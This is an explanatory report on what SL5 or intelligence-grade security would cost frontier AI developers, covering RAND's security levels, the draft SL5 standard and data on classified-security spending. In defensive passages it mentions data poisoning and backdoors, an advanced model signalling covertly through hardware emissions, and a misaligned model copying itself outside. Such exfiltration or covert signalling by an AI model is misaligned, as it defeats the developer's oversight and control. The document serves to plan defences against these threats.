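# What intelligence-grade security would cost AI developers, and who should pay for it

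## What intelligence-grade security means for an AI developer

Intelligence-grade security is protection comparable to what a government gives its top-secret programmes: guarded rooms, vetted staff, and computers with no link to the internet. Some security specialists and policy analysts want the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to adopt it so that foreign intelligence services cannot steal or tamper with their models. These private businesses recruit researchers from many countries, sell access to their models online and compete to release new ones quickly, all of which is hard to combine with this kind of secrecy. What the protection includes affects both how much it would cost them and who should pay for it.

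### What a developer has to protect

An AI developer's most valuable file contains its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American policy research organisation, focuses on that file partly because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, which matters to a state that wants a model for hacking or weapons work.

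A state that steals a model's weights gets one working model, whereas a stolen research method improves every model it trains afterwards, provided it has the chips and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have made each of its own later models markedly more useful.

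Code contains many of those methods, so a state would want to read it. Training data is less secret, since developers collect much of it from public websites or buy it from commercial sellers. The larger worry is that an attacker might add something harmful to it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that an adversary could poison the data or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a later trigger sets off. They also list the model's outputs as an asset, because a rival with enough of its answers can train an imitation on them, a practice known as distillation.

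Intelligence-grade security also means protecting the integrity of the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to automating AI research, whose models write code and run experiments with little supervision. A state that could not steal the developer's lead would still have reason to sabotage its research or corrupt a model that others rely on.

RAND's 2024 report dealt only with the theft of weights, not the rest of the longer list, and that difference greatly affects cost. Weights run to terabytes, so a developer can keep them in a few places and restrict how fast data leaves. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to cross a line of ten gigabits per second, but about three months to cross a line of one megabit per second. These measures don't protect an idea that a researcher can explain in conversation. Protecting ideas means restricting people, so Brass-Gershovich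 and colleagues expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity for research secrets than for weights. They suggest that a company might reasonably protect the two to different levels.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale, which most of the debate now uses, runs from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL1 to SL5). RAND defines each level by the type of attacker that a system at that level can probably defeat. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

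| Level | Attacker | Most that one operation can draw on | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; a programme to detect insider threats |
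| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus decades of state infrastructure | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of defence |

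The budgets understate what a state can do, because it has already paid for most of its tools and can reuse them. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 SL4-level operations a year. SL5-level operations are rare, limited to the handful a government cares about most. RAND also worded its top level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. Intelligence-grade security corresponds roughly to SL5, and RAND's list for that level includes protection equivalent to what top-secret intelligence requires.

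RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It thought that developing and installing the missing measures might take around five years, and doubted that this would happen without outside prompting. It also expected that a company would probably need help from the national security community to complete them. Models connected to the internet were the hardest to protect, and no company could then defend one against the most capable states.

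That judgement dates from 2024, and part of it is already out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can now build SL5 data centres with proven technology. This applies only to inference, which means running a model after training has finished, and the design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and tight physical access. Those restrictions might suit an intelligence agency that wants to query a finished model, but they would suit a research team, which changes its software every day, much less well.

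The experts did not agree about the upper levels either. Some told RAND in 2024 that SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, and others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that threatened productivity, collaboration and company culture. For example, some wanted to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

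### How the US classified system works

RAND based its top security level partly on the US government's classification system. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for that system. An official marks information secret if its disclosure could cause "serious damage" to national security, and top secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave".

A clearance is a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the particular information. If that information faces an exceptional threat, a few senior officials can create a special access programme, which has stricter entry rules and limits the number of members.

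The most sensitive secrets stay inside a SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, which is a room or building that the government has accredited as meeting a construction standard called ICD 705. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with soundproofing and alarms. Thiergart and colleagues note that someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if the material lies in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. Walls alone do not stop the faint electrical and radio signals from computer circuits and cables, which a nearby listener can sometimes decode. Measures against this, known as TEMPEST, include metal shielding, filtered power supplies and a ban on wireless devices.

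Classified computers run on separate networks. The strictest form of separation is an air gap, which means the protected system has no network connection to the outside world. People still have to move data across the gap, usually on physical media, and a determined attacker can exploit those transfers. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 ways of stealing model weights. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump designated the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as national manager for the government's classified systems.

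Finally, the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, has authority to review each agency's programme on site. Companies that hold classified information follow a parallel set of rules, the National Industrial Security Program (NISP).

### What a company can copy

A company with enough money can reproduce most of the physical system. It can build to ICD 705, shield its server racks, lay an isolated network and post guards. It can also restrict access by need to know and require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the weights.

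Vetting employees is harder. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the government's background questionnaire, with interviews of referees for the most sensitive jobs. But a company can use only sources that the law opens to private employers. The researchers acknowledge that such vetting has inherent limits, and they leave open whether it could ever be good enough against an attacker who can spend years placing or recruiting an employee. If it could not, a developer would need a classified contract, an information-sharing arrangement with the government, or a new law.

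Under the executive order, only authorised officials can classify information, and only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A developer that trains a model with its own money for its own customers therefore cannot classify the weights. It can dismiss or sue an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it cannot invoke the penalties that protect classified information.

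A company can only partly reproduce independent inspection. Under the draft standard, its chief security officer or a site security manager, rather than a government official, accredits its secure rooms. The company can hire outside testers, as RAND recommends from SL2 upwards, but they work for the company they are testing and have no power to close a room.

Government can also tell developers what foreign intelligence services are attempting, much of which it keeps secret. Washington appears to want to do more. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a June 2026 directive that tells agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

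### Three kinds of cost

Security of this sort costs a developer money, speed and talent.

The money pays for building and running secure facilities, including construction, shielding, duplicate equipment, guards and security engineers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is first built, and that some must be included then.

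Intelligence-grade security would slow research and delay releases. Under RAND's SL5 measures, for example, if a critical system fails inside the isolated network, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even while the service is down. Smaller delays would be more common, such as waiting for a reviewer to approve code or for a second authorised person to arrive.

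Talent covers the people a developer would lose or have to wait for because they could not pass the vetting, would spend months waiting for it, or would prefer to work elsewhere. The conditions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe explain why. At the fourth security level for research secrets, employees would report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The fifth level would ban remote work on those secrets and might include living quarters on site.

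A developer can to some extent limit the disruption to its research by spending more on security. Well-designed software that lets researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it takes money to build, but it allows more of them to keep working. A company that skipped that expense would have to deny more people access. Construction spending alone could therefore look low even though the security measures had slowed research or led people to resign.

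### Why no total exists

No one has published a total for what SL5 would cost an AI developer, partly because there is no finished example to price. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the non-profit project behind the draft standard, says that current best practice at the leading developers falls short of SL5, and RAND's secure inference centres still need detailed design and prototypes.

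The specification is incomplete too. The March 2026 draft is version 0.1 and covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. Official guidance is at a similar stage. NIST, the US standards agency, released its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July as an initial public draft. Even a complete specification could be used to price only the first of the three costs, because delayed experiments and researchers who turn down the job don't appear on a supplier's invoice.

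Analysts can study organisations that already face similar security demands. RAND did this for a related question, drawing lessons for AI developers from how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules. For cost, the closest comparisons are defence contractors, cloud companies that run classified data centres, and industries required by law to secure themselves. The useful facts about each are what the security cost, what it slowed, whom it kept out, whether anyone adopted it voluntarily, and who paid. None of them matches an AI developer exactly. A defence contractor, for instance, usually has a government customer that wants the secrecy and helps to pay for it, whereas most of an AI developer's customers want a fast model at a low price.

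## The draft Security Level 5 standard and what it would slow down

The draft SL5 standard is the closest thing to a specification that an AI developer could give a builder, a chip supplier or a personnel office. It contains no prices, but it describes in some detail what researchers would have to stop doing, so it is the best starting point for judging how much the standard would slow a developer down.

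### Who wrote it and how developers would use it

Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the standard for the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. About 100 people do the task force's technical work, including security engineers from the leading AI companies, government specialists and firms that rent out data-centre space. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed does not imply agreement with every requirement. NIST (2026) put the standard on the agenda of its July workshop on AI data-centre security, alongside a RAND standard for SL3.

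The document is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which means it takes existing government controls and adds to them only where SL5 demands more. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 such controls in the online edition of June 2026. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information, so a developer would also have to meet a large body of ordinary high-security rules.

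The draft standard assumes an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, with 1,000 experts and $1 billion. Besides hacking, such an attacker is expected to recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, enter buildings and plant harmful data.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to work under SL5 today. Version 0.1 of the standard therefore covers only the measures that take longest to put in place, such as a shielded building or a redesigned chip. A developer would pay for these measures early, but most of the slowdown would come only after it switched to SL5. The task force expects that on the present path SL5 will probably arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research, which is too late for the situation the standard mainly addresses.

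The cost also depends on how many models need this protection. The strictest rules apply only to "covered models", which are those above a capability threshold that each developer sets for itself.

### The network and the weight enclaves

The developer would keep a covered model, along with the systems for training it and using it inside the company, on an air-gapped network. No part of that network may be open to the public, so the developer could not sell access to the model from there over the internet. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, said it was an unsolved problem whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). The draft standard predicts that by the time SL5 applies, the most capable models will earn more by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. If that prediction is wrong,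 lost sales could exceed every other cost of SL5.

Within the air-gapped network, the weights are kept in weight enclaves, smaller isolated zones that each occupy a single building and run as little software as possible. Anything that accesses the weights directly has to run there, including training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), inference, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations). Researchers elsewhere on the network can send in code and questions through a controlled boundary.

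The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires all code to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters an enclave, so that the machines can confirm nobody has altered it since its approval. The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. Machine-learning researchers commonly type a few lines, look at the result and then decide what to type next. With a covered model, they would have to write a complete program, submit it and wait.

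How much this slows research depends on how long each approval takes, which the draft standard does not specify. Suppose a researcher needs 20 attempts to find a fault. If testing and signing take an hour each time, the researcher waits 20 hours. If an automated system approves each attempt in five minutes, the total falls to an hour and 40 minutes. A developer could therefore avoid much of the delay by automating approval, provided the system was strict enough to stop a skilled attacker's code.

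The rules are looser on the rest of the air-gapped network. Researchers there could run code that has not had a full human review. So could AI models that design their own experiments, as long as the experiments run in confined machines with few privileges. But because the whole network is cut off from the internet, a researcher could not look up documentation online, install a software package on impulse or use another company's AI model.

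The network can cover several sites. Each link between them needs two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Government bodies and their contractors can use a stronger class of device that the NSA certifies. A private developer would need the government's cooperation to get these devices.

### Why a cap on theft also stops distributed training

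Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data can leave, so even an intruder who had defeated every other defence would need a long time to copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit, because it depends on the model's size and on how long the developer wants to delay a theft.

If a model's weights fill two terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the connection is limited to one megabit per second, a full copy takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. A thief would have to use the connection's full capacity for all that time without anyone noticing.

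Now suppose the developer wants to train the model at two sites that exchange a two-terabyte update once a day. Sending 16 trillion bits in the 86,400 seconds of a day requires about 185 megabits per second, which is 185 times the limit. Any limit high enough to allow this would also let a thief take the whole model in one day, because each update is as large as the model. Smaller updates would help only if the developer could shrink them much further than a thief could shrink the weights.

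The draft Security Level 5 standard does not allow enclaves at different sites to connect directly, and larger transfers between them must go on encrypted physical media. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, that a developer might run reinforcement learning at several sites and carry the updates between them every day. Conventional training exchanges updates after every step, far more often than a courier could carry them. A developer that had planned to spread a training run over several sites would probably need one site with enough power and chips for the whole run, and it would have to choose that site years ahead.

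The same limit affects some kinds of research much more than others. At one megabit per second, nearly 11 gigabytes can leave each day, which is a great deal of text, so researchers who only ask the model questions might hardly notice. Researchers who study the model's internal state would notice at once, because if one layer of the model represents each word fragment with 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, the connection can carry only about six of those representations per second. Their analysis would have to run inside the enclave, under the ban on interactive coding, and send out only a summary.

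### Buildings

The draft SL5 standard would require every server, cable and screen on the network to be in a "Red Zone", a space built to SCIF rules. Any office from which staff use servers elsewhere would also have to be a Red Zone. The draft allows for such offices, in San Francisco for example. Thiergart said in her talk that a developer would want them because it would be extremely hard to get all the leading engineers to move to the desert, next to the data centres.

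A Red Zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and those must be sealed and shielded. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are not allowed inside. Researchers could not work on protected material from home, and inside the zone they could not join video calls or check their phones while an experiment ran.

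The machines that hold covered models need a second layer of shielding. Thiergart and colleagues specify rack enclosures that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. They worry that someone nearby could pick up the signals, and that an advanced model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages out. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run through hardened conduit or have alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

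A developer has to settle most of this before construction starts, but the draft standard is not yet specific enough for it to do so. The draft leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. According to the draft, the right SCIF rules also depend on which threats the developer wants to guard against. A company worried only about stolen weights could build less than one that also wanted to protect its research ideas and prevent sabotage.

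### Chips

AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, work inside ordinary host computers. An attacker who has taken over the host should still not be able to read the model, so the draft gives the accelerator control of its own memory. The accelerator would also store its own encryption keys, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only signed programs and resist physical tampering.

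Current commercial chips do not meet all of these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on the host's processor. Chipmakers also do not design commercial chips to resist an attacker who can physically open the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues for dedicated hardware modules to protect weights, and counts defending weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

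Even with signed programs, an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data. The chip could accept operations only in an approved order, which researchers have explored in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, developers could bundle operations into larger programs and check each bundle as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues note that bundling needs no help from chipmakers but makes the developer's software more complex. It would also slow anyone with a new idea about how a model should compute, since they would need a newly checked bundle before trying it on a covered model.

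These features have the longest lead time in the standard because they take years to develop and a chipmaker has to include them before it sends a design to manufacturing. A developer that has not asked for them by then cannot influence that generation of chips. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. If they do not, the six-month switch will not be available at any price in the form the draft describes.

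### People

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. At the lowest two levels, employees sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. From the third level up, they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. At the fourth level and above, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they accept restrictions on what they may do after leaving the company. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

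Two authorised people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest level. Two must also be present whenever anyone is in a Red Zone. A researcher moving a copy of a model late at night would need a colleague with the right authorisation, and a visiting technician would need an escort throughout.

The March draft is unclear about how many employees need the highest level. All access points to the SL5 network are in Red Zones, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Taken literally, this means every researcher with a desk on the network would need the same vetting as a weight custodian. The SL5 Task Force's later *Personnel Screening* refers instead to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, who might number a few dozen rather than most of the research staff. If the standard adopts the narrower rule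 throughout, far fewer researchers will have to choose between intrusive checks and changing employers.

Even under the narrower rule, a developer needs to have investigators, people to judge the results, a monitoring team and lawyers who know what an employer may ask in each place where it has staff, all before the switch.

### Outside hardware and data

A state could tamper with equipment before it reaches the developer. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers keep an inventory of suppliers, extend security terms to the suppliers' subcontractors, and inspect critical parts, using X-rays among other techniques. Developers would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. If no supplier is trustworthy enough, they might have to develop a component themselves. These measures have to begin when the developer first chooses its suppliers.

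Data is harder to screen, because a model needs so much of it and an attacker can hide instructions or backdoors in material that looks normal. All training data, test questions, prompts, code, images, audio and video from outside would first go to a physically separate staging area. Software would screen each item and hold anything suspicious for human review. Researchers could no longer train on a new dataset the same day they found it.

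If a developer brought in ten billion documents and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have ten million documents to check. At a minute each, that would take one person more than 80 working years. The draft standard allows a developer to review only a sample, which makes the job possible but lets the developer rely more heavily on the software.

The software also does not yet work well enough. The draft standard describes the best available defences as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". It would have developers invest in detection research, record which version of the software checked each item, and rescan old data when detection improves. For now, developers would face the full delay but get only partial protection.

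### How much slower would research become?

No published study measures how much an air gap or a weight enclave slows AI research. The task force has yet to measure this. It is recruiting research fellows through MATS, a training programme. The MATS page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* lists "benchmarking researcher productivity" as a possible project, along with building a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies.

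The closest real case is South Korea's financial industry, where regulators required firms to keep internal networks physically separate from the internet. The rule also covered fintech companies that write payment and banking software. Developers kept their data apart from their programming tools and, as Asia Business Daily reported, needed approval each time they moved source code in or out. That resembles the boundary of a weight enclave fairly closely.

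According to the Asia Business Daily's *Urgent Need to Ease Network Separation Regulations*, the Fintech Industry Association said that network separation cost a start-up of about 25 people an extra 500 million won, or 20 million won per employee, and pushed productivity below 50%. The association wanted the rule relaxed, and its figures are industry claims rather than measurements, so they show little beyond how strongly the firms objected. The same article reports that the payment companies Toss and Kakao Pay paid fines of 37.2 million and 69.6 million won for breaking the rule, both far below what the association said compliance would cost even a small start-up.

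Other evidence supports this but doesn't reliably show how large the effect was. *A Study On Operation for DevOps Using Zero Trust* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes falling development productivity and efficiency at fintech firms under the rule. An opinion column, *Fintech Network Separation Regulations and the Principle of Technological Neutrality*, blamed the rule for many developers' reluctance to work in the industry. The regulator's view carries more weight because it had enforced the rule. In August 2024, the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* acknowledged that physical separation, together with limits on the use of personal credit data, had been a barrier to research and development.

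South Korea has since relaxed the rule in stages, starting in January 2023 with research and development in the cloud. In January 2026 the Financial Services Commission proposed an exemption for cloud-based software (*Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry*, 2026). In May it set out measures to let firms use AI both to develop services and to counter new cyber threats (*Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation*, 2026). It offered selected firms one year of temporary relief for a second round of testing in the autumn. Isolation had become a greater disadvantage because the most useful new tools were outside the isolated networks. An AI developer is better placed than a bank because it can run its own models inside its isolated network.

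People who work on SL5 commonly expect it to cause a serious slowdown. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme division of information usual in US government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Researchers would know less about one another's results, wait for more approvals and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with.

Thiergart and colleagues hope to limit the slowdown mainly by applying the standard's strictest rules only within a small zone, the weight enclave. People could write code, plan experiments, train smaller models and query a covered model from outside the enclaves, though still in a windowless room with no internet connection. This should help a good deal with that kind of work, but much less with work that changes or inspects the largest models. Nobody has published what share of a leading developer's research involves changing or inspecting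 those models.

SL5 could hinder safety research more than other research. Much of safety research involves examining the most capable model available: trying a new form of safety training, looking for ways around a monitoring system, or searching the model's internals for signs of deception. Results from a smaller model may not carry over. This work needs broad access to the models that SL5 would put out of reach, and interpretability falls inside the enclaves by definition. One proposal for saving bandwidth is to remove a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Safety researchers often read that reasoning to look for signs of trouble, so they would have to do this checking inside the enclave.

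Weak security also endangers safety work. An attacker who corrupted the data used to train a monitoring system could make it overlook dangerous behaviour. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might try to copy itself to an outside computer, and the authors expect most defences against foreign states to help against that as well. The measures that slow research would therefore also improve safety directly to some extent. Whether that improvement would justify the slowdown depends on how long each experiment has to wait, which nobody has measured.

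Developers can reduce the disruption by starting early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short essay addressed to a company's head of security, proposes steps that barely affect daily work. A company could lay the extra network cables now and leave them unused. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they rely on and prepare substitutes, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also let researchers try out a secure way of using the weights and improve it in response to their complaints while the old way was still available. The essay contains no data, but its reasoning is sound, because a company that waits for an emergency will have to impose whatever tool it can build quickly. Early preparation does not ease the ban on interactive coding or the limit on outgoing data, which take effect only when the developer switches SL5 on.

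### What the authors have not settled

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, in its June 2026 text, still lists the main uncertainties of the March draft. One is whether any long-distance connection can withstand attack by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in series. If none can, training across several sites will depend on couriers. Another is whether anyone can build software that reliably detects poisoned data.

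Thiergart and colleagues also doubt one of their own rules, and ask whether a company that accredits its own secure rooms gains meaningful assurance.

The biggest uncertainty is still whether private vetting can be good enough. The draft standard does not yet settle how to give equivalent checks to people who are not US citizens, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the proposed monitoring. Thiergart considers the government's own clearances too slow for the industry, and she noted that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. The two-person rule is partly a response to weak vetting, since it prevents a single planted employee from removing the weights, but an attacker with years to prepare and $1 billion to spend might place or recruit two.

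The SL5 Task Force is developing two routes for vetting staff. A developer could use the five private sensitivity levels without any government role, although information from the government would make them much more effective. Or it could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and approves its staff. The task force regards the partnership as the stronger protection, but a partnership requires the government's agreement. Without that agreement already in place, a developer that decided to move to SL5 could not count on having the stronger vetting six months later. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

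## What American contractors and cloud companies spend to hold secrets

American companies that do classified work already follow many of the rules that the draft SL5 standard would bring to AI developers, and the US government used to estimate the cost every year. The last full estimate, for fiscal year 2017, is in the *2017 Report to the President* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that inspects agencies' security. It put government spending on protecting classified information at $18.39 billion, and spending by private companies in the NISP at another $1.49 billion.

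### Where the government's money went

Agencies sorted their spending into nine categories.

| Category | Spending, fiscal 2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and maintaining classified computer systems | $6.59 billion | 36% |
| Security management, oversight and planning | $5.45 billion | 30% |
| Physical security | $2.63 billion | 14% |
| Personnel security | $2.14 billion | 12% |
| Education, training and awareness | $836 million | 5% |
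| Classification management | $388 million | 2% |
| Operations security and counter-surveillance | $238 million | 1% |
| Declassification | $103 million | Under 1% |
| Unique items | $27 million | Under 1% |

Guards, vaults and background checks accounted for about a quarter of the spending, and protecting computers accounted for more than a third. An AI developer would probably spend a larger share on protecting computers because it owns far more computing equipment than a typical agency. It could skip most of the work of classifying and declassifying documents, but that work made up less than 3% of the total.

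Government spending had more than doubled since 2008, when it was $8.64 billion. Part of the increase came from adding the intelligence agencies to the figures in 2013. Industry's spending changed much less, falling from $1.21 billion in 2008 to $1.07 billion in 2013 and then rising to the 2017 figure.

The government spent about 12 times as much as industry, partly because it holds far more secrets. It also does some of the contractors' security work, such as investigating their staff, approving their computer systems and warning them about foreign spies. A developer without a government partner would have to pay for whatever substitutes it could find.

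### How the Pentagon surveyed industry

The industry figure comes from a short survey. According to the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*, 3,888 company sites had approval to store classified material. The department sorted them into five classes by the size and complexity of their security programmes. It sent the survey to all 513 sites in the top four classes and to a random sample of about a third of the 3,375 in the lowest.

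Each site's security officer reported how much the site spent on security labour that year and what share of its total security cost that was. If an officer reported $600,000 of labour and a share of 75%, the site's total came to $800,000. The Pentagon filled in missing answers using data from similar sites, removed extreme values, and multiplied the average for each class of site by the number of sites in that class. Roughly 70% of the sites it approached gave usable answers.

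The method is deliberately crude. Officials and industry representatives developed it in 1995 because they wanted something that would not be prohibitively expensive, according to a companion *Supporting Statement* from the Department of Defense. Six industry groups accepted it the next year. The form takes about half an hour to complete.

The $1.49 billion averages about $383,000 for each of the 3,888 sites. Marko Hakamaa, a former background investigator, reported that 743,000 contractor employees had access to classified information in 2017, so the same sum comes to about $2,000 a person. A developer with five sites and 3,000 employees would spend about $2 million a year at the per-site rate or $6 million at the per-person rate. These amounts would be trivial for a company that spends billions on chips, and they aren't realistic estimates of what intelligence-grade security would cost.

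### Why the averages mislead

Most of the sites are small. The Pentagon does not publish spending by class, but if each of the 3,375 sites in the lowest class spent $150,000, they would account for about $506 million. That would leave $984 million for the other 513 sites, or about $1.9 million each. The biggest 21 sites, which most resemble an AI developer's campus, presumably spent many times more. The Pentagon also removed extreme values, which may have excluded some of the heaviest spenders.

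The figure per person is also low because the 743,000 includes many contractor employees with access who do their classified work in government buildings or belong to company sites that store no secrets. Their employers do not pay to build and guard the rooms where they read classified material.

The survey also suits offices better than data centres. At a site where labour makes up most of the cost, an officer who slightly misjudges its share will still estimate the total fairly well. At a site full of shielded computers, labour might be 20% of the cost, so $1 million of labour would imply a total of $5 million. If the officer guessed 15% instead, the estimate would rise to $6.7 million. Few contractors in 2017 ran anything like a modern AI data centre, and prices have risen by roughly a third since then.

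A smaller problem is that the Pentagon drew its list of sites from its own database, so it may have missed contractors that answer to other authorities, such as the CIA. But the Pentagon's security agency oversees an estimated 90% to 95% of classified contracts, so the gap is probably modest unless the missing contracts are unusually expensive.

In other respects, the contractor figures may overstate a developer's costs. ISOO used the upper end of the survey's statistical range rather than the middle, although the margin of error for the smallest sites was only about 10%. Contractors also have to satisfy several agencies at once, and their representatives complain of conflicting instructions. A developer that set its own rules would avoid that expense, and it could spread the cost of a guard force or monitoring centre over thousands of employees at one site.

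### What became of the estimates

ISOO dropped the annual totals the following year. It had already warned that nobody could audit or reconstruct the figures agencies sent in. Its *2018 Report to the President* left out the usual statistical summaries because, as director Mark Bradley explained, the office needed more uniform and accurate ways of collecting data. The industry survey did not recover either. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which took over the Pentagon's oversight of contractors in 2019, later applied to renew it. But DCSA's *Supporting Statement* repeats the earlier site counts exactly and bases its expected response rate on the 2017 results.

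Agencies still report some costs, and the figures show why Bradley was dissatisfied. They reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO wrote in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that it could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had counted it differently.

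A difference in how the spending was counted seems the likelier explanation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that DCSA alone spent $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people over roughly the same period. That spending covers more than investigations, but it did not collapse in 2023. The 2017 totals came from the same kind of reporting, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

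The cost of inspecting contractors is better documented. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA spent $163.2 million in fiscal 2025 overseeing more than 12,500 cleared company sites, including those that hold no classified material. That is about $13,000 a site. The agency's staff carried out more than 4,600 security reviews that year, recorded 815 violations and approved computer systems. Inspectors for a handful of AI developers would need rarer skills but would still cost very little compared with the security they inspected.

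### What a secure room costs

Builders have better figures on the cost of security than accountants do. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives military planners a formula for budgeting SCIFs and applies it to a 7,500-square-foot example inside a brigade headquarters. Ordinary office space would cost $252 a square foot. Building it as a SCIF adds $202, and security labour, which includes a team that watches the builders, adds another $227. The total is 2.7 times the cost of ordinary office space.

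The example assumes a low or medium threat and no TEMPEST shielding. A developer defending against the most capable states could not make either assumption. By the Corps's factors, a shielded facility with the highest threat rating and more than 50,000 square feet of space would cost 3.7 times as much per square foot as ordinary offices, or about $930 if the base price stays the same.

These are 2012 prices. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a trade article, gives a more recent range of $350 to $1,000 a square foot. Even $1,000 may be too low for a large shielded office today, because the government tightened ICD 705 in March 2025. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that the new construction rules include stronger shielding against radio signals, and that lawyers at Holland & Knight described the rules as the largest change in 15 years.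 At $1,000 a square foot and 150 square feet per researcher, a developer would pay $150,000 to build space for each researcher.

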